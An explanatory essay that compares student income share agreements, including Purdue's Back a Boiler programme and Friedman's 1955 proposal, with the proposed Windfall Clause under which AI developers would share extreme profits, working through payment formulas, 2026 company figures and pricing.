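# Claims on Future AI Windfalls: What Income Share Agreements Show About Enforcing Them

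## Sharing a person's income and sharing a company's profits

An income share agreement (ISA) is a contract in which a student receives money or training now and owes a fixed percentage of later income for a set period. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a similar contract for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). A developer that signed it would promise, before any large profits were in sight, to give away a rising share of its profits if they became enormous. The proposal defines a windfall as an annual profit of about 1% or more of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. One percent of GWP is currently more than $1 trillion.

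No company has ever earned that much, so nobody has seen whether such a promise would hold. But universities, training schools and investors have written ISAs on and off since the 1970s, and have dealt with pricing mistakes, regulators and lawsuits. Their experience is the closest guide there is to what people do when they have promised a share of an uncertain income and the income then arrives.

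In each contract, a promisor owes a share of its future income to a claimant. A "human capital contract" is any contract that gives an investor a share of a person's future earnings in return for money or training now. The ISA is its usual form in education.

### How an income share agreement works

Four provisions determine what a student owes. The percentage is the share of income that goes to the claimant. The trigger, which most ISA providers call the income threshold, is the income at which payments start. The term is the number of months or years for which the student must pay, and the payment cap is the most the student can ever owe. According to *Federal Shake-Ups and the Rise of Income Share Agreements* (2026), a podcast from the US law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, the percentage is often 2% to 10%, the term two to ten years, and the cap 1.2 to 2.5 times the sum advanced. Percentages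 can vary more widely. In *The Emergence of Income Share Agreements*, Ritter and Webber (2022) found a range from 1% of income to 20% or more for each $10,000 of funding.

*Income Share Agreements*, a 2023 report by Zaber, Steiner and colleagues at the research institute RAND, gives an example with a percentage of 8%, a trigger of $30,000 and a term of 48 months. A graduate earning $25,000 pays nothing. After a raise to $40,000, the graduate pays $3,200 a year, which is 8% of the whole salary, not just the part above the trigger. If the graduate then loses the job, the monthly payment falls to zero, and in this example the zero payments still count towards the 48. Other contracts don't count months of low earnings towards the term, so a bad year delays the remaining payments but doesn't reduce how many are owed.

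A payment cap limits how much the claimant can collect from a high earner. Suppose the student in the example had received $10,000 under a cap of 1.5 times that sum, or $15,000. A student earning $40,000 a year would pay $12,800 over four years. A student earning $100,000 a year would pay $32,000 over the same period without the cap, but with it would reach $15,000 before the end of the second year and owe nothing more.

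A borrower owes the principal of a loan, plus interest, whatever they earn. An ISA has no principal or interest, and the student's obligation ends when they reach the cap or the end of the term, even if the claimant has lost money. Students who earn little therefore receive a kind of insurance, and students who earn a lot pay for it, often paying more than they would have on a loan. Zaber and colleagues point out that high earners usually cannot avoid this by paying early, because they normally have to pay the full cap to end the agreement.

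An ISA also differs from a share in a company, though people often describe it as equity in a person. A shareholder can vote, keep the share for as long as the company lasts, and receive part of what is left after the company pays its costs. The holder of an ISA has no say in which job the graduate takes, and the claim expires and is usually calculated on gross income. Winston Berkman-Breen, a lawyer for the advocacy group Protect Borrowers, complains in Insight Into Academia's *The Promise and Peril of Income-Share Agreements* that using gross income ignores everything else a graduate has to pay for.

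Because of the cap, ISA investors earn their return from large numbers of ordinary salaries, and a graduate who becomes a billionaire pays them at most a small multiple of the tuition. The Windfall Clause, by contrast, yields little or nothing in ordinary outcomes and a great deal in one very rare outcome. Capped ISAs can therefore show how promisors behave when they owe a few thousand dollars a year, but they provide little evidence of how anyone behaves after a colossal success. That evidence has to come from other contracts.

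### Friedman's proposal and the market since

The idea of selling "shares" in a person's future income goes back to the economist Milton Friedman. According to *Milton Friedman and the finance of higher education* (Barr, 2016), he and Simon Kuznets mentioned it briefly in a 1945 book, and the first worked-out version appeared in an essay ten years later.

*The Role of Government in Education* (Friedman, 1955) starts from the lack of security for loans that finance training. If the borrower fails to pay, the lender cannot sell the trainee as it could sell a building, and the investment yields nothing unless the trainee co-operates by working. The returns to training also vary widely with ability, energy and luck. If lenders offered fixed loans against future earnings alone, many borrowers would default, and lenders would have to charge everybody a rate high enough to cover the losses, which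 would break usury laws and put off borrowers who had other assets to lose. Friedman proposed financing education the way risky businesses raise money, by selling shares. An investor would "buy" a share in a person's earning prospects, and the gains from successful graduates would make up for the losses on the rest.

Friedman would have preferred private investors to do this, but he also sketched a government scheme. For every $1,000 advanced, the student would pay x per cent of all future earnings above y dollars a year. The government would set y near the average earnings of people without the training, choose x so that the scheme paid for itself, and collect the money along with income tax. Friedman's student would pay a share only of the earnings above the threshold, while the modern ISA takes a share of the whole salary. With the RAND figures, 8% of the earnings above $30,000 comes to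 $800 a year on a salary of $40,000, a quarter of the ISA payment. Friedman's formula also has no payment cap. In both respects, and in having a public body as claimant, the 1955 scheme looks more like the Windfall Clause than most later student contracts do.

Friedman saw no legal obstacle to such contracts, though he granted that they amounted economically to "partial slavery" and that the public might condemn them for it. He suspected they were rare mainly because of the cost of administering them: people move, investors need accurate statements of income, and the contracts run for a very long time. Emigrants might still owe their share, but collecting it abroad could cost more than it was worth, so the most successful would have a reason to leave. Friedman thought a national government could manage these problems. A claimant on a multinational company's profits would face the same ones.

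The ISA market that developed was small, and its growth did not last. Yale University tried a version in the 1970s and gave it up. Purdue University started a programme in 2016, and by 2019, according to the law firm Reed Smith, several other colleges and skills-training providers had followed. Zaber and colleagues cite a trade association's estimate of $300 million in new ISAs in 2020, about a fortieth of that year's private student lending, and a count of "at least 60" institutions offering them. In April 2021 Kaufman (2021), writing for the group now called Protect Borrowers, still described ISAs as increasingly prominent. That year federal regulators began to treat them as a form of credit. Horn's *The Effectiveness of Purdue's Income Share Agreement Program* recounts that Purdue later paused its programme, and by 2023 the trade association was defunct. On 1 July 2026 the US government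 ended Grad PLUS, the federal loans that had let graduate students borrow up to the full cost of attendance. The Troutman Pepper Locke lawyers had expected ISAs to benefit, but so far the new borrowers have gone to conventional lenders. *Sallie Mae And Navient Miss Earnings As Graduate Student Loan Volume Doubles* (Farrington, 2026) reports that graduate lending doubled in the third quarter while both companies fell short of expected earnings. *6 trends we're watching after the end of Grad PLUS* (Schraeder, 2026) lists private loans, tuition discounts and new state loan schemes among the responses of colleges, states and lenders, but no ISAs. New ISAs are mostly being offered outside the US. In Croatia a Zagreb university has introduced them under an €800,000 agreement with the European Investment Fund, according to CE Report's *Croatia launches ISA student financing model backed by EIF deal*.

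Supporters blame the law for the slow American recovery. In *New Legislation Would Expand Student Access to Affordable Education Financing*, Pollack (2026), writing for Jobs for the Future, a non-profit organisation that promotes income-based financing, argues that tax and disclosure rules made for fixed payments leave providers unsure how to comply. A bill that members of both parties introduced in Congress in June 2026 would write separate rules. It would limit payments to 20% of income and forbid collecting them from anyone who earns less than two and a half times the federal poverty line, or $39,900 in 2026. The complaint has some merit, and Turner (2026), in *Can Private Markets Fill the Gap?*, also finds legal barriers to lending based on a course's results. But when students needed money in the summer of 2026, only ordinary loans reached them in large numbers. Income share agreements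 are still a small part of the market seventy years after a famous author proposed the idea, which should temper any expectation that claims on future income are easy to set up.

### Why people want a claim on an AI windfall

The case for a claim on AI profits rests on the possibility that AI could lower wages or remove jobs, possibly to the point where many people cannot sell their labour at any useful price, while the money that once went to wages ends up with the owners of very few firms. O'Keefe and colleagues give several reasons to expect such concentration. Automation moves a company's income from its workers to its shareholders, who are already a wealthy minority. Digital markets tend to favour large firms, because serving another customer costs little and a service often improves as more people use it. AI also favours firms that combine many kinds of data and many lines of business,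 because a system that has learned one task may carry part of that learning over to the next.

This forecast is uncertain, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that economists are far from agreed. If skills transfer badly between fields, there could be a separate monopoly in each industry rather than a single giant. The Windfall Clause does not depend on the forecast being right, because signatories owe little or nothing if no company earns a windfall. Taxes could reach the same profits, and O'Keefe and colleagues welcome such public measures. But a tax mainly benefits the citizens of the state that levies it, and people in countries without a leading AI company would have no state that could tax these profits for them.

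Asking developers now makes sense because the promise has a much lower expected cost before a winner emerges. If ten developers each think they have a 1% chance of earning a windfall, and the promise would cost the winner $100 billion, the expected cost to each at signing is $1 billion. Goodwill from employees, customers and governments may offset some of that. O'Keefe and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that directors of an American company, who must act in its interests, could lawfully sign. Once a winner has emerged, the losers have no windfall to share, and signing would cost the winner the full $100 billion.

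A developer that signs because it will probably never have to pay has given little evidence that it would pay. When the money falls due, the developer can save the full amount by breaking the promise, and it has already received all the benefits of signing. The expected cost of the promise also rises as a windfall becomes more likely, from $1 billion to $20 billion if the chance reaches one in five.

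### What the two promises have in common and where they differ

A student and an AI developer would both be promising part of an income that nobody can predict, and most of the payments would come years after signing. Both also control that income. A graduate decides whether to take the better-paid job, work fewer hours or move abroad, and a company decides how much to spend on research and in which country and subsidiary its profits appear. Friedman's remark that a return on training depends on the trainee's co-operation therefore applies to a company's profits too. Both also know more about their prospects than the claimant does. Students have some idea of their own ambitions, and a developer learns what its unreleased systems can do before anyone outside.

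The differences are easier to see side by side.

| | Student under an ISA | AI developer under the Windfall Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Promisor | A person | A company, often with many subsidiaries |
| Received at signing | Tuition, training or money | No money; possibly goodwill |
| Claimant | An investor, lender or school | A "distributor" that passes the money on for public benefit |
| Income that counts | Earnings, usually gross | Profits before income tax |
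| Trigger | Around an ordinary starting salary | Extreme profits, around 1% of GWP |
| Share | Fixed percentage | Percentage that rises with profits |
| Stronger party | Usually the claimant | Probably the promisor |

Since 1955, critics have objected to human capital contracts as partial slavery. That objection doesn't apply to a company's promise to share its profits, which is something investors buy every day. But a company's promise is harder to enforce in one respect, because a company, unlike a graduate, can split into a parent and a subsidiary, merge with a rival or transfer its business to a new legal entity. It may do so for reasons unrelated to the promise.

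The lack of a payment at signing probably matters more. A student who has had the training has received something in return for the promise, which strengthens the claim in court and very likely makes the student feel obliged to pay. An investor who puts up $10,000 also has to estimate what the promise is worth, and loses money if the estimate is wrong. Nobody pays for the promise under the Windfall Clause, so there is no price to show whether informed people expect the developer to pay.

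An investor also has a reason to chase late payers. Members of the public have much less reason to, because each person's share of even a vast sum is small. The distributor would have to act for everybody, and it might have little money for lawyers until the first payment came in. Its opponent would be a company with annual profits larger than the tax revenue of all but a few governments. In the ISA market, the party owed money is usually the stronger one, and much of the legal trouble has come from regulators protecting students against the firms that wrote the contracts.

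Some ISA failures are therefore more relevant to AI than others. Those that arose because the promisor was poor, inexperienced or badly informed are weak evidence about a large company with good lawyers. Supporters of a windfall promise should worry more than ISA investors did about failures that arose because the promisor controlled the income and could hide or move it. The following sections each test one part of the comparison, beginning with how much an AI developer would owe.

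## What the Windfall Clause would make AI developers pay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a windfall clause in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book on the risks of advanced AI. Under his proposal, a company would agree in advance that its shareholders could keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and that anything above it would go to humanity as a whole. O'Keefe and colleagues developed the suggestion into a contract design. Their numbers are only illustrative, and they write that they are "not very confident" that companies ought to adopt the clause.

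### The parties and the aims

The contract is between the company, called the signatory, and the distributor that receives the money. O'Keefe and colleagues say a university or even a nation could sign, but they focus on private companies, which lead AI development. The formula counts the profits of the whole corporate group, whatever business earned them. This avoids having to decide how much of a search engine's profit comes from AI, but a signatory with a large older business would also owe money on profits unrelated to AI.

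O'Keefe and colleagues set six aims for the payment rule. Outsiders should be able to check easily whether a signatory has paid what it owes. The amount should depend on the size of the world economy, because a profit that looks like a windfall today could look modest after decades of fast growth. The payments should be large enough to make a real difference to the unemployment and inequality that motivate the clause. A signatory should owe a small amount as its profits approach the windfall level. Earning more should always leave it better off. And it should keep enough money to reinvest, so that it can still compete with companies that haven't signed.

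Some of these aims conflict. Larger payments do more for the public but put a signatory at a greater disadvantage against its rivals. O'Keefe and colleagues deal with this by keeping the payments tiny until a company is so profitable that it has little to fear from competitors.

The small early payments let the company and the distributor practice. After several years the company is used to paying, and mistakes in the arrangement come to light while little money is at stake. The payments also give the distributor a reason to set up its procedures. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect people to negotiate those procedures more on their merits before there is a fortune to divide. A signatory that had been paying would find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound. ISAs have no such period of small payments.

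### The formula

The illustrative formula works like a progressive income tax. It divides a company's annual profit into brackets, set as percentages of that year's gross world product (GWP), and applies a higher rate to each successive bracket.

| Slice of annual profit | Share owed from that slice | Total owed by a company at the top of the slice |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of GWP | 0% | Nothing |
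| 0.1% to 1% of GWP | 1% | 0.9% of its profits |
| 1% to 10% of GWP | 20% | 18.1% of its profits |
| Above 10% of GWP | 50% | 46.8% of its profits, if they equalled GWP |

If P is the company's profit and W is GWP, a company in the 20% slice owes 0.00009W + 0.2 × (P − 0.01W). The first term is what it owes on the slice below the 20% one, and the second is 20% of its profit above 1% of GWP.

In O'Keefe and colleagues' first example, a company's profits equal 2% of GWP. It owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of GWP, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of GWP, and 20% of profits above that. The total is 0.209% of GWP, or about a tenth of its profits. In their second example, a company makes $5 trillion in profits in 2060, when they assume GWP will be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion, and $464 billion on the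 last $2.32 trillion. The total of $488.12 billion is more than Americans gave to charity in 2018.

The 1% and 20% rates follow familiar ones. A typical Fortune 500 company, one of the largest in the US by revenue, already gives about 1% of its pre-tax profits to charity, and the US federal corporate tax rate is 21%. The 50% slice is there mostly for completeness, since a company that kept 20 cents of every dollar of sales as profit would need sales worth half of GWP to reach it.

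These rates are low for a company that only just earns a windfall. If its profits equal exactly 1% of GWP, it pays less than 1% of them. With GWP at roughly its current level of $120 trillion, that means paying $10.8 billion out of $1.2 trillion. The large sums come only from profits well above that level.

A signatory would also have to pay tax. American companies can deduct charitable gifts only up to 10% of their taxable income. Beyond that limit, if no other deduction applied, an extra dollar in the 20% slice would cost the company 20 cents under the clause and 21 cents in federal tax, leaving it 59 cents. In the 50% slice it would keep 29 cents. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively recommend that a suitable tax should replace the payments, and suggest that an independent body could decide which taxes qualify. They would not want a badly designed national tax to cancel a working global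 clause, but they concede that it would be very hard to write a contract that distinguishes suitable taxes from unsuitable ones. Signatories would be tempted to dispute whether a tax qualifies, because a favourable ruling could save a company hundreds of billions of dollars.

Many ISAs take a percentage of the whole salary once it reaches a threshold, so a raise from $29,999 to $30,000 would cost the graduate in RAND's example $2,400 a year. The Windfall Clause avoids this problem by applying each higher rate only to the profit above its threshold. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that no point on the scale gives a company a sudden reason to hold its profits down. The total payment never jumps, but a company deciding where or when to report a profit will look at the rate on the last dollar. Keeping $100 billion of profit out of the accounts saves $1 billion just below the windfall level and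 $20 billion just above it.

The formula also treats each year separately, so the amount a company owes depends on when it earns its profits. At current GWP, a company that earned $2.4 trillion in one year and nothing in the next would owe $250.8 billion. If it earned $1.2 trillion in each year, it would owe $21.6 billion in total. A signatory therefore saves a great deal by spreading its profits evenly. A developer that lost money for a decade before its breakthrough gets no credit for those losses. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the accounting rules need more work, especially so that companies can reinvest prudently without owing more as a result.

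O'Keefe and colleagues also use the 2060 example to estimate what signing would cost. Suppose a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of owing $488.12 billion every year from 2060 onwards. They discount the payments at 10% a year, because later payments are worth less today, which gives $649 million. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave in 2015. However, they multiply by 0.9 for each year of waiting. The usual method is to divide by 1.1, which gives about $1.08 billion.

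When payments begin affects the cost much more than the method does. If payments began ten years after signing instead of 41, the same 1% chance would cost about $20.7 billion. The argument that a developer can sign at almost no cost was therefore much stronger when a windfall seemed decades away.

### What companies would owe in 2026

In 2018 GWP was about $86 trillion, so a signatory would have started to pay once its profits passed $86 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues found that only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, had passed that threshold. It would have owed about $250 million on its profits of $111 billion. Apple, then the most profitable technology company, earned $59.5 billion after tax and would have owed nothing. The clause counts profit before tax, but Apple's pre-tax profit was also below the threshold.

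Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, has now passed it. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) puts the company's net income for the quarter ending in October at $65.3 billion. Nvidia reports operating income (profit before tax, interest and investment gains) of $77.5 billion, and its pre-tax profit was probably close to that. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* reproduces the company's forecast of a tax rate between 16% and 18%. At those rates, its net income implies a pre-tax profit of $78 billion to $80 billion.

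Four quarters like that would bring in about $310 billion, or 0.26% of GWP. The formula would charge nothing on the first $120 billion and 1% on the other $190 billion, so Nvidia would owe about $1.9 billion a year, less than it returned to shareholders in an average week of the same quarter. Nvidia would owe something even if the estimate of GWP were much too low, because GWP would have to exceed $310 trillion to put the company below the threshold. That conclusion doesn't depend on the boom continuing, since Nvidia's operating income for the last two reported quarters alone was $141.2 billion, already above the $120 billion threshold.

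O'Keefe and colleagues thought a company was unlikely to move quickly from owing nothing to earning a windfall, and they relied on the years in between to give it practice in paying. But Nvidia's operating income grew by 115% in a year. At that pace, a company would go from 0.1% of GWP to 1% in about three years. It would make perhaps three payments, none larger than about $11 billion, before the rate on extra profit rose to 20%. Nvidia may not keep growing so fast, but its record shows that a company may not stay in the middle slice for long.

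Anthropic, a leading AI developer, would owe nothing. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter on revenue of $17 billion. Four quarters at that level would bring in $68 billion, and even if all of it were profit, that would be only a little over half of what a signatory must earn before it owes anything.

Much of the money that customers and investors give to model developers passes to the companies that supply their computing. Data centres supplied about 93% of Nvidia's revenue, and Anthropic blamed its loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. If only model developers had signed the clause, it would currently collect nothing, because Nvidia, which has the profits, would not be bound by it. O'Keefe and colleagues define an eligible company as one that builds or uses AI systems capable of earning a windfall,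 or tries to. Nvidia arguably qualifies because it also releases its own AI models, but people campaigning for the clause might not think to ask it to sign.

Profits may move from chips to models as the industry matures, or spread across several kinds of company. If they spread, the public would receive far less. Ten companies that each earned 0.9% of GWP would together owe $96 billion a year at current GWP, while a single company with the same total profits would owe $1.93 trillion, twenty times as much. People who had lost their jobs to AI would need just as much help in either case.

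### Paying by other measures, or in shares

O'Keefe and colleagues describe several alternatives to a charge on annual profits. One would base the charge on market capitalisation, the total value of a company's shares. They call this especially promising because a company can't easily push its market value down without angering its shareholders. But investors often value a company for what they expect it to earn later, so a developer could owe a large sum in a year when it made a loss, and might have to borrow to pay it.

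Terms could also differ between companies, with smaller obligations for those more likely to earn a windfall. This would even out the expected cost of signing, but the public would receive the least from the company most likely to earn one.

A signatory could instead pay in shares, issuing new ones to a non-profit once its profits or market value passed an agreed level. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest doing this with contingent convertible bonds, a form of debt that the holder can exchange for shares only if a stated event occurs. The non-profit would hold the bonds from the day of signing and could convert them when the company earned a windfall. The shares would carry no votes, partly because handing over control of a company raises its own legal problems.

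After the conversion to shares, nobody needs to calculate each year what the company owes, and the non-profit keeps its stake even if profits later drop below the trigger. But a shareholder without votes has to accept whatever dividend the directors choose to pay. Nvidia's next quarterly dividend is 25 cents a share, or about $6 billion in total. A non-profit with a tenth of the shares would receive roughly $600 million, which is less than 1% of the profit Nvidia made in the quarter. To get more, it would have to sell some of its shares.

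O'Keefe and colleagues also favour shares because they could make it easier for a signatory to attract investors. Investors might avoid a signatory if the clause would take part of their return, which would give an advantage to developers that had promised nothing. With a share-based clause, the company could raise money by offering new investors preferred shares, which entitle their owners to payment before the non-profit, but this would come at the public's expense. AI developers constantly need new capital, and each issue of preferred shares would put more people ahead of the non-profit, so the clause would need to limit how much the company could promise to others first.

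The last of the main alternatives limits what investors can receive. Once the dividends on a share reached a fixed total, any further money due on it would go to the public. OpenAI adopted a similar profit cap in 2019, limiting its first investors to one hundred times their investment. A profit cap is almost the reverse of the payment cap in an ISA, because it limits what the owners keep but not what the public receives. It also directly limits individual shareholders' gains, unlike a charge on the company.

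The level of a profit cap is hard to get right, though. At one hundred times the investment, every $10 billion investors put in would entitle them to $1 trillion before the public received anything. The total also grows with the amount a company raises, regardless of the size of the world economy. O'Keefe and colleagues add that the company would end up with shareholders who could never receive another dividend.

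### Who would receive the money

O'Keefe and colleagues describe three bodies that could distribute the money, but don't choose between them. The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would be a panel of experts in fields such as public health and economics, who would give grants to the projects that did the most good per dollar. Several experts would have to approve each grant, to guard against corruption. The Windfall Trust would hold the money for everyone alive, in equal shares, and could pay it out or invest it. The AI for Good Fund would pay specialist teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals, under a board that might include governments, AI companies and elected representatives.

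The payments would be small if divided equally among everyone. In a world of ten billion people, the $488.12 billion in the 2060 example would give each person $49 a year, and the Nvidia payment would give each less than 25 cents. Even a very successful clause could not replace lost wages around the world at these rates, though dividing the $488.12 billion among only the poorest billion people would give them $488 each a year, which would matter a great deal to them. O'Keefe and colleagues cite evidence that some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, do more good than giving out the same amount in cash. They conclude that a basic income should not be the only use of the money.

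No AI developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause in the six years since the proposal came out, but the idea led to an organisation called the Windfall Trust. The Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes a body that would manage the payments on behalf of all humanity and provide a basic income, starting with the poorest people and gradually raising the minimum that anyone receives. At that stage, its founders were asking about law, governance and how to get the money to people.

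The organisation now works mainly with governments. Its chief executive, Adrian Brown, leads work to prepare governments and institutions for economic disruption from AI, focusing on labour markets, income protection and public finances, according to Bloomberg CityLab's profile *Adrian Brown*. Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents policies for responding to job losses and to a lasting decline in the value of human labour. According to the Institute for the Future of Work's page *Windfall Policy Atlas*, these include worker retraining and universal basic capital, which would give everyone a stake in income-earning assets. Windfall Trust's announcement calls on governments to draw up a plan and does not mention a contract with AI developers.

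## How a share of uncertain future income is priced

An investor who gives a student $10,000 in return for 3% of her salary has to estimate, for each year of the contract, how likely she is to earn enough to owe payments, how much she will earn if she does, and how much to discount a payment made that year. Working out what an AI developer gives up by promising part of a windfall requires the same estimates.

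### The value of a claim

The value of a claim today, V, is the sum of the expected payments, each reduced for the wait:

V = Σ s × pₜ × Yₜ ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Here s is the percentage of income, pₜ is the probability that income in year t passes the trigger, and Yₜ is the expected income if it does. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return the investor could expect from an equally risky investment. The sum runs over every year of the term.

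Suppose a graduate has a four in five chance of earning $50,000 in the fifth year and a one in five chance of earning $15,000. With a share of 3% and a trigger of $20,000, the expected payment is 0.03 × 0.8 × $50,000, or $1,200. An investor who wants 8% a year would pay $817 for it today. Applying the 3% share to the average salary of $43,000 would give $1,290, which is too high because the investor collects nothing if the graduate earns $15,000.

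A payment cap makes averages even less reliable. If a student is equally likely to owe $10,000 or $40,000 over the whole term, depending on her career, the average is $25,000. A $25,000 cap lowers that average to $17,500, because she would then pay either $10,000 or $25,000. An investor who applied the cap to the average would miss this drop, so the cap has to be applied to each possible career before averaging. A time limit also lowers the value, because it cuts off the later years, when most people earn the most.

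### One contract, three graduates

*Student Selection into an Income Share Agreement* (Mumford, 2020) describes the terms that Purdue University offered its mathematics students. For each $10,000 they received, students owed 3% of their income for eight years, with a trigger of $20,000 and a cap of $25,000. Mathematics graduates who went straight into a job started on an average of $66,287.

The table applies those terms to three starting salaries. It assumes that the graduate makes the first yearly payment one year after receiving $10,000, works throughout and gets a 2% raise every year. The last column shows the interest rate on a loan with the same payments.

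| Starting salary | First payment | Total paid | Equivalent interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $900 | $7,725 | −5% |
| $66,287 | $1,989 | $17,068 | 13% |
| $110,000 | $3,300 | $25,000 (the cap) | 29% |

The low earner pays back less than she received, so her rate is negative. The main alternative for these students was a Parent PLUS loan, a federal loan that a student's parents take out. At the rates Mumford uses, 7.1% interest and a 4.2% fee, it would cost any of the three families $15,950 over ten years. By the same method, that comes to about 9.5% a year, which is higher than 7.1% because of the fee and the interest that builds up before repayment. If a student discounts later payments by about 5% a year, the ISA is cheaper than the loan for anyone who starts on less than about $59,000.

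The cap removes most of the last payment for the graduate on $110,000, which lowers her rate only slightly, from about 30% to 29%. A graduate who started on $200,000 would also pay $25,000, but would finish in the fifth year, at a rate of about 49%. Promisors who reach the cap sooner therefore pay a higher rate.

The wait before the first payment matters just as much to the investor. If the middle earner had received her $10,000 two years earlier, while still studying, and made the same payments, the rate would be about 9% instead of 13%.

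A student who signs doesn't know which of these graduates she will become. Mumford simulated ten years of earnings for Purdue's applicants and found that more than 90% would pay less in total with the Parent PLUS loan. A cautious student might still sensibly choose the ISA, because its payments are lowest when she can least afford them.

### Purdue's Back a Boiler programme

Purdue offered these contracts from 2016 to 2022 in a programme called Back a Boiler. Mumford told Horn in an interview that the programme grew out of a passing remark that the university's president, Mitch Daniels, made to Congress in 2015. When Daniels then told the head of the university's foundation and its chief lawyer to start an ISA, they agreed and afterwards looked up what one was. The programme was open only to students who had used up their federal loans. Purdue aimed to charge about as much as a competing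 product, the Parent PLUS loan, and investors did not bid on the price.

Purdue sorted its majors into eight groups by expected earnings and charged students in better-paid fields a smaller share of their income. A chemical engineering student owed between 2.57% and 3.93% of income, and a sociology student between 4.52% and 5.42% (Pollack 2025, *Promising New Insights From Purdue University's ISA Program*). Mumford explains that sophomores got worse terms than seniors because Purdue had to wait longer for their payments and because they were more likely to switch to a lower-paid field. The contracts ran for 80 to 116 months. Payments began after a six-month grace period for finding work and starting to save (Edelman 2022, *Back a Boiler*).

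Graduates who were looking for work, or working full-time for less than $20,000, owed nothing, and those months still counted towards the term. Graduates who left the workforce to study or to look after family had to make up the missed months later, up to 60. No student could sign away more than 15% of income in total. Purdue at first capped payments at 2.5 times the funding and later lowered the cap to 2.3 times.

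The Purdue Research Foundation kept its 2016 percentages for the next two years, as it announced in *Purdue's Back a Boiler to hold rates flat for second year* (2018). By then the first seniors had been paying for only about six months, so there was almost no evidence about whether the prices were right.

Some of the money came from outside. ISM Education Loans, an Indiana lender, committed $1 million at the start, according to Purdue University's *ISM announces $1 million support for Purdue education funding program* (2016). Inside INdiana Business' *Millions Raised For ‘Back a Boiler’* reports that the foundation raised $10.2 million and that its second fund had 11 investors. Students received $20.8 million over the life of the programme.

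Students complained mostly about cost. The Hechinger Report's *Twilight of income share agreements to pay for college* describes Grace Gusler, who took $5,000 through an ISA after her first year and expected to pay back about twice that. She had paid off most of her other student loans early, but leaving the ISA would have cost her the full cap of $12,500. Andrew Hoyler, an airline pilot who appears in USA Today's *These colleges let students ditch extra loans* (2019), was more content. He paid Purdue 8% of his salary, about $300 a month, and valued the protection if he lost his job, though he stood to pay more than on a loan as his salary rose. The Student Borrower Protection Center (2022), now called Protect Borrowers, demanded that the investors refund everything students had paid, or that Purdue do so if the investors refused.

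When a contract charges successful graduates more, some of them will always feel overcharged, and newspapers are more likely to hear from them than from graduates who paid nothing. But Purdue also made the cost hard to see. It stated at the top of its disclosure form that the ISA was not a loan. It could have printed a table of rates like the one above, though it couldn't have quoted a single interest rate, since the rate on one contract could be anything from −5% to 29% or more.

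Pollack reports from payment records that by 2024 between 58% and 74% of the students had paid less than they would have on a Parent PLUS loan, depending on how many pauses the loan would have allowed. In Mumford's simulation, by contrast, more than 90% would have done better with the loan. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because many graduates are still paying and ISA payments grow with salaries while loan payments stay level. Pollack expects the share who have paid less to fall somewhat. Still, a likely reason for the gap is that the simulation used starting salaries, which only people with jobs can report, while the real graduates included some who lost work in the pandemic and others who stayed at home for a time.

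Purdue predicted the differences between fields well, since students in different majors paid back fairly similar amounts. Students who had paid less than they would have on the loan had starting salaries of about $55,000, which was $8,000 to $12,000 below the others. So the foundation could use past graduates' earnings to price agreements for a group of sociologists or engineers, but not to predict which sociologist would do well.

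### Why Purdue stopped, and what investors earned

In June 2022 the university attributed the suspension to a change of contractor. *Purdue University Suspends Income-Share Agreements, Its Loan Alternative* (Tamez-Robledo, 2022) reports that Launch Servicing was replacing Vemo Education, which had drawn up and serviced the contracts, and that Launch would collect on old ISAs but not create new ones. Edelman, who ran the foundation, told The Hechinger Report that a federal order against another ISA provider had also interrupted the foundation's talks with investors about a new round of funding. Mumford adds that Daniels was leaving, that his successor did not champion the idea, and that federal pandemic aid was going to the students who would otherwise have signed.

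The programme stopped that summer because Purdue lost Vemo. Purdue could have hired another company or done the work itself, but the returns gave it little reason to. Mumford puts the return so far at a little under 6% a year, and thinks Purdue would probably have earned more by investing the money in the market. The return may rise, because the graduates' best-paid years are still to come. It is well below the 13% that the average mathematics graduate would pay in the example, partly because students received the money long before their first payment and partly because some had breaks in employment.

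Most of the outside investors were foundations that didn't expect to earn much. They did see a non-financial benefit, since students with an ISA were about three percentage points more likely to graduate than similar students without one. Yale did worse than Purdue as an investor. About 3,300 students joined its plan between 1971 and 1978, and the university had to bail it out in 1999. The return figures come from too few programmes to show what ISAs earn in general, but neither university's results give investors much reason to expect a profit.

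An investor who wanted to sell an ISA before it ended would have had trouble agreeing on a price. Suppose the average mathematics graduate has made three payments and has five left, which will total about $11,000 if all goes well. A buyer who wants 6% a year would offer about $9,200, and one who wants 13% would offer about $7,700. Neither offer allows for the chance that the graduate will quit her job. She knows more about that than any buyer, and Herbst and Hendren (2021) argue in *Opportunity Unraveled* that such private knowledge has kept investors out of this market altogether. Purdue's contracts also covered more than 150 majors on many terms, and few had ended, so a buyer had no long record of repayments. From 2021 a buyer also had to consider that a regulator or court might reduce what the graduate owed.

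### What a claim on an AI windfall is worth

The same formula prices a developer's promise under the Windfall Clause, except that the share rises with profit and there is no payment cap or final year.

These changes reverse the effect of uncertainty. For a graduate who expects to earn well above the trigger, a wide spread of possible incomes makes the ISA less valuable to the investor, who loses money in the bad cases and has their gains capped in the good ones. Under the Windfall Clause, a wide spread makes the claim more valuable. With GWP at $120 trillion, a company certain to earn $2.4 trillion would owe $250.8 billion. A company with an even chance of earning $4.8 trillion or nothing would have the same average profit, but its expected payment would be $365.4 billion, because more of the profit would fall in the 20% slice. Pricing the clause from a developer's average forecast will therefore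 undervalue it.

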